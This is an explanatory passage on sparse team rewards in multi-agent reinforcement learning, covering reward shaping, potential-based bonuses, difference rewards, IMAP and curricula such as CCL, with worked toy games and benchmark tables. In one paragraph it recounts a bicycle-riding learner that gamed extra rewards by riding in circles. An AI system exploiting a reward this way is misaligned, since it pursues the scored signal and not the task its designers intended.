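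In one task, each of four agents knows one number, and the team has to produce all four in order. The untrained model succeeded in 1.6% of attempts. If all problems were equally hard, about 12% of groups would contain at least one success, or roughly four of the 32 groups in each training update (computed). These rare successes were enough for the teams to learn from, and after 200 updates they succeeded in 93.2% of attempts on new problems.

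Jha and colleagues also tried rewarding each agent only for its own correct answer, but this reached just 12.5%. Because an agent's number helps only its teammates, many agents learned to wait for the others' numbers and never sent their own. Training the model to imitate successful teams reached 34.9%.

The other task is a maze with 391 rooms and 27 dead ends, one of which is the exit. The untrained model succeeded 2.6% of the time, so successes were at least as common within groups as in the number task. Yet reinforcement learning raised the rate only to 13.5%. When the model first learned from demonstrations in smaller mazes, it succeeded 84.9% of the time before reinforcement learning and 89.6% after, so most of the improvement came from the demonstrations.

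How much learners gain from a rare success probably depends on why the team succeeded. In the number task, early teams in which every agent announced its number once succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that exchanged direct messages, so success was a sign of a useful habit. In the maze, a team may succeed because the exit happens to lie along the first path it tries. Jha and colleagues also used different models for the two tasks and trained each version only once, so other explanations are possible.

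At a high success rate such as 85%, all eight attempts succeed in about 27% of groups (computed). The rewards in such a group differ only because of the penalty on text length. Standardization cancels the penalty's factor of 0.25, as it would the scale of any small bonus, so the update depends only on how brief each attempt was.

The number task becomes harder as the team grows, for the same reason the pump does. If each message gets through and is recorded correctly with probability q, an agent in a team of N collects all the numbers with probability q^(N − 1). If q is 95%, this probability is 86% for four agents and 46% for sixteen (computed). Jha and colleagues tested their four-agent policy in larger teams without further training. It kept its advantage over the alternatives with up to twelve agents, but every method performed poorly with sixteen.

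## What does a denser reward gain, and what can it spoil?

When success is rare, designers often reward progress as well. This can make a large difference, as it did for QMIX in the StarCraft II battles above. A denser reward might help by making successes easier to find, by making it clearer which agent was responsible for them, or by being easier for the value function to represent. Many methods help with only one of these problems.

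### The same estimate from fewer examples

In the six-agent dispersion game, a pairwise learner ends with a weight of −0.1875 for every pair, whether the reward is sparse or dense. Given enough data, the dense reward can't improve the learner's choices and only helps it reach those weights sooner.

Suppose the learner computes its least-squares fit from N random joint actions. Chance makes some joint actions more common in the sample than others, so the estimated weights differ slightly from the exact ones. Let e(a) be the part of the reward that the exact fit misses, and let x be the product for one pair: +1 if its two agents chose alike and −1 if they didn't. Once N is well above 22, the number of independent quantities, the error in that pair's weight is approximately

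(1/N) × Σ e(a)x, summed over the N examples

Each term averages zero, because the missed part is uncorrelated with everything the learner can represent. Its square is simply e(a)², because x² = 1. Therefore

variance of the estimated weight ≈ (mean squared error of the exact fit)/N

That mean squared error is 1.406 for the sparse reward and 0.094 for the dense one, so the learner needs 15 times as many examples of the sparse reward for the same precision. To reduce the typical error to a tenth of the weight, it needs about 270 examples of the dense reward or about 4,000 of the sparse one. With twelve agents, the ratio rises to 31 (computed).

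Whatever the pairs can't store also acts as noise while they learn the rest. Under the mixture of experts, the noise in a pair's term also includes the effects of all the other pairs. The sparse reward then needs only 3.2 times as many examples as the dense one, mainly because the dense one needs 6.25 times as many as it does under the factored rule (computed). Castellini and colleagues observed slower learning with the mixture of experts and likewise attributed it to more variable rewards. Their training curves for dispersion games cover only the dense version, so those curves don't test the 15-fold difference.

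How many trials a denser reward saves depends on the learner and the game. A joint learner gains nothing, because it can't learn anything about other joint actions from a near miss. A pairwise learner that tried each of the 64 joint actions once would get the exact weights from either reward, but larger teams have too many joint actions to try them all. The saving is greatest when the learner can represent the denser reward exactly. For the pump with six broken parts, an additive learner can work out the per-part contract from seven suitably chosen joint actions. Under the all-or-nothing contract, it needs about 5,700 random ones to learn each technician's effect to within about 10% (computed).

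### When near misses point the wrong way

In the Platonia dilemma, exactly one of the six agents should send, and most random attempts fail because too many do. A designer might therefore give a reward of 1 for each idle agent. But then the team gets 5 when one agent sends and 6 when none do. Additive and pairwise learners already make the mistake of choosing silence under the original reward. Under the new reward, a joint learner also chooses silence, because it learns that reward correctly.

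A more careful designer could pay 6 for a single sender and subtract 1 for each agent who would have to switch to reach that outcome. The best joint actions are now the right ones, but a pairwise learner still gets it wrong (computed):

| Senders | Task reward | Pay per idle agent | Pay by distance from success | Pairwise fit to pay by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6.31 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.69 |
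| 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4.94 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4.06 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.94 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |

The additive fit also gives silence the higher value, 6.78 against 5.84. To correct the choice, the designer has to account for the form of the value function. With s senders, a reward of 6 − (s − 1)² is also highest for a single sender, and a pairwise value function can represent it exactly. The designer could also subtract c(s − 1)² from the task reward. The pairwise learner then chooses a single sender once c exceeds about 2.63 (computed).

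An additive learner can't give all six successes the same value and still rank them above silence, so the designer has to choose one of them. Adding 0.8 to the team reward whenever agent 1 sends is enough. The additive learner assigns idling a value 0.75 higher than sending for each agent, and the bonus outweighs this difference only for agent 1. The learner then picks "only agent 1 sends", which is also the best joint action under the combined reward (computed). This repair is simple, but the designer must already know a successful joint action.

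The bonus can be temporary. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a method, PIES, that gradually reduces the extra reward to zero during training. In the Platonia dilemma, the additive learner would return to silence if it trained on uniform data after the bonus ended. But if the data stay close enough to the plan, the learner keeps following it without the bonus.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

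A designer who doesn't know the solution may want a bonus that speeds up learning without changing what is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to construct one for a single agent. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a guess at how promising it is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an additional

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

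where γ is the discount factor. The agent earns a bonus for reaching a promising state and gives it back on leaving. Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel, and if the end has potential 0, the discounted bonuses sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This sum is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy remains the best.

Bonuses that don't come from a potential can change the best policy. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a learner on a simulated bicycle whose extra rewards made it worthwhile to ride in circles. If the bonuses had come from a potential, with no discounting, a full circle would have earned a total bonus of zero.

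*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the guarantee to several agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, a potential-based bonus changes an agent's total reward by the same constant whichever policy it follows, so its best responses stay the same. The Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, therefore stay the same too. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves a converse, that for any bonus not based on a potential, there may be a game whose equilibria it changes.

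But the guarantee doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a two-agent game. One agent first chooses between a safe state, worth 9, and a risky state, where the reward is 10 if both agents pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Without a bonus, the agents learned to match in 72% of cases. With potentials that led them towards a match, they always did. When the highest potential was on the mismatch, they never settled on matching and took the safe 9.

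Even with this bad potential, the learners didn't settle on a mismatch, which isn't an equilibrium. They did settle on one when given a bonus without the required form, which paid 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for a mismatch. With that bonus, a mismatch was worth 30 in total, a match 20 and the safe state 9 (computed).

### Why a potential can't help in a one-shot game

In a one-shot game, every joint action leads from the same start state to the same end state. The bonus therefore adds the same constant to each joint action's reward and fitted estimate. This doesn't change any ranking or softmax choice, and the learner still can't represent the reward. If the end state's potential depended on what the agents had just done, the bonus would vary, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

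Potential-based shaping has a similar limit in longer tasks. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a potential has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the learner's initial value estimates. This shifts the estimates for all joint actions in a state equally. A factored learner with separate terms for each state can store this shift exactly, so its errors stay the same. In the three-round dispersion game, for example, it would still understate the value of the first round by a factor of eight (computed). Potentials can help agents find rare successes and see which steps led to them, but they don't make a value function more expressive.

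A potential that depends on actions can do more. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the agent then has to add the potential back to its value estimate when choosing. In a one-shot game, the learner would fit R − Φ and choose by that fit plus Φ. Because least-squares fits are linear, this sum equals the ordinary fit to R plus the part of Φ that the factors can't represent. If Φ is twice the pay by distance in the table, a pairwise learner in the Platonia dilemma estimates 3.63 for a single sender and 3.00 for silence, so it chooses correctly (computed). But the missing information now comes from the designer's formula, which the team has to evaluate for whole joint actions.

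### Equilibria that are not worth keeping

Preserving every equilibrium isn't always desirable. In the sparse dispersion game, a team that splits 5–1 or 6–0 earns nothing, and no agent can change that by switching alone, so these 14 joint actions are equilibria, along with the 20 perfect splits. Under the dense reward, none of the 14 is an equilibrium, because an agent in the larger group can always increase the team's reward by switching (computed). Agents who improve their choices one at a time could get stuck under the sparse reward but would reach a perfect split under the dense one.

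No potential could remove these 14 equilibria. *ARMS* (2026), which studies automatic reward shaping for teams, gives a different condition for preserving equilibria. With the other agents' policies fixed, the new reward must rank every course of events for an agent in the same order as the old one. The dense dispersion reward helps in this game because it distinguishes between failures that the sparse reward scores equally, but for the same reason it doesn't meet this condition.

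### Giving each agent its own share

Other methods deal with the problem of credit. A difference reward gives agent i only the difference that its own choice made:

Dᵢ = R(a) − R(a with agent i's action replaced by a default)

Difference rewards come from the COIN framework, which Devlin and Kudenko list among methods that require knowledge of the reward function or the joint action. Without that knowledge, a learner has to estimate what reward the team would have received had one agent acted differently. COMA, one of the algorithms that made almost no deliveries in the warehouse test, makes a similar estimate using a critic that evaluates joint actions.

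This works for the pump's per-part contract. With "no repair" as the default, each technician gets 1 for a repair and 0 otherwise, whatever the others do. Under the all-or-nothing contract, however, Dᵢ equals the team reward. If all six make their repairs, removing any one repair would lose the full 6, so each technician gets 6. If anyone fails, everybody gets zero, so nonzero rewards are as rare as before.

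Difference rewards also don't solve the representation problem. In the Platonia dilemma, with idling as the default, a lone sender gets 6, two senders get −6 each, and all other agents get zero. With random partners, sending therefore earns 6 × 1/32 − 6 × 5/32 = −0.75 on average, and idling earns 0. The team reward favours idling by the same amount (computed), because the difference reward only subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own action, which can't change how that agent's actions compare on average.

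### Learning a dense reward from results

Return redistribution trains a model to predict an episode's total reward as a sum of smaller rewards, one for each step or for each agent at each step. The agents then train on these smaller rewards. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the reward across both time and agents and uses potentials to argue that its method preserves the equilibria.

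A one-shot game has only one step, so the model can divide the reward only among the agents. If it has one term per agent and minimizes squared error, it learns the same function as an additive learner, and that learner's distorted estimate becomes the new reward. This would help in the pump example, where the model would reward every repair, but in the Platonia dilemma it would reward agents for staying idle.

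IMAP, a recent method by Bui, Mai and Nguyen, in *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, learns its rewards by comparing whole episodes. At each step, agent i has the learned reward

rᵢ = qᵢ(its observation, its action) − γvᵢ(its next observation)

and the team's learned reward is a weighted sum of these, with weights αᵢ that are never negative and add up to one. An episode's score F is the discounted sum of the team's rewards. For two episodes with different results, the model gives the better one a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(F_better − F_worse)) of being better, and training raises this probability. A critic then learns from the team's reward, while each agent's policy learns from that agent's own reward.

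Bui and colleagues tested IMAP on SMACv2, a newer set of StarCraft battles, with a reward only for winning or losing. They also used MAMuJoCo, in which several agents control parts of one simulated robot, and withheld its rewards until the end. The table compares IMAP with MAPPO trained on the final reward, with a version that predicts a dense reward directly, and with a version of IMAP in which all agents share the same credit:

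| Task | Final reward only | Dense reward predicted directly | IMAP, shared credit | IMAP, own credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss 5 v 5, wins | 0.0% | 27.0% | 43.5% | 44.0% |
| Protoss 10 v 10, wins | 0.0% | 21.4% | 31.7% | 33.6% |
| Terran 5 v 5, wins | 32.0% | 38.1% | 45.3% | 46.8% |
| Zerg 10 v 11, wins | 4.6% | 8.7% | 14.4% | 17.2% |
| Hopper, total reward | 189 | 296 | 296 | 361 |
| Reacher, total reward | −489 | −358 | −317 | −182 |
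| HalfCheetah, total reward | 1,824 | 2,479 | 3,329 | 3,854 |

IMAP with own credit had the highest average in all nine battles and all four robot tasks. In the battles, most of the improvement came from spreading the reward over time. Giving each agent its own credit added only 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points, often less than the standard deviation across the five runs. It made a clearer difference in the robot tasks Hopper and Reacher. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons don't isolate the cause of each gain, because every version collected its own training data.

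The mathematical guarantee is also narrower than readers might infer from the results. It limits how far the agents' separate updates can depart from improving the learned score, which may differ from the real result. The model uses only the order of the episodes' results, so it can rank episodes well and still misjudge how much better one is than another. The main bound also assumes that agents learn from complete returns, but in the experiments the agents relied on the critic's estimates as well.

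IMAP still needs a first success, because with a win-or-lose reward the model learns nothing until the team has had at least one win and one loss. It also doesn't solve the representation problem, because each qᵢ depends only on what one agent sees and does. From uniform data, it would learn no preference in the sparse dispersion game, and in the Platonia dilemma it would give silence the highest score (computed). In longer tasks, though, an agent can often see what its teammates did earlier, so a one-agent term can reflect some of their coordination.

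Bui and colleagues also calculate how much an agent's own action can reveal about success. They consider tasks where certain groups of agents can succeed together and extra effort never hurts, as when at least one of several independent pumps must run. Their theorem gives a minimum signal that depends on the chance of success, how much the agents explore and how many must succeed together, but not separately on the size of the team. For a single group whose agents each choose between two actions by coin flip, the signal is 0.125 with two agents and 0.0015 with six (computed), measured as the variance of each agent's average success rate across its two actions, summed over the agents. The theorem doesn't cover the Platonia dilemma, because there a second sender turns success into failure.

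### Starting with easier tasks

A curriculum leaves the reward sparse and makes success more common by starting with easier tasks. Suppose five of the pump's six technicians have learned on pumps with fewer broken parts and now make their repairs 90% of the time. If the sixth flips a coin, the pump runs in about 30% of attempts, compared with one in 64 when all six flip coins (computed).

*CCL* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) generates such a sequence of tasks automatically. It starts with goals very close to the agents and creates new tasks by combining and modifying old ones. It can change the goal for some agents but not others, so one agent's part can get harder before the rest. It favours tasks that the team completes about half the time, since agents learn little from tasks they always or never complete. (The printed formula has a sign error and would favour the opposite.) Each round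 includes some old tasks so that the agents don't forget them.

The five test tasks pay 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise. These are the success rates after training, averaged over three runs:

| Task | MAPPO without a curriculum | VACL | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp-Use | below 1% | 94.7% | 98.4% |
| Lock and Return | below 1% | 95.4% | 99.1% |
| Simple-Spread | below 1% | 90% | 99% |
| Hard-Spread | below 1% | 91% | 95% |
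| Push-Ball | 2% | 90% | 96% |

VACL, an earlier curriculum method, also reached at least 90% on every task, so a good curriculum mattered far more than CCL's particular features. But POET, another automatic curriculum, reached 80% on Push-Ball and stayed below 1% on both Ramp-Use and Lock and Return. Lin and colleagues mention the memory needed to store old tasks as a drawback of their method.

A curriculum mainly solves the problem of rare success, but it can also help a limited value function by changing its training data. In the climb game, for example, practice on easier versions could raise the share of right actions above the 47% that an additive learner needs to prefer the best outcome. CCL's results don't test this, because CCL trains its agents with MAPPO, whose critic doesn't divide the value of a joint action among the agents.
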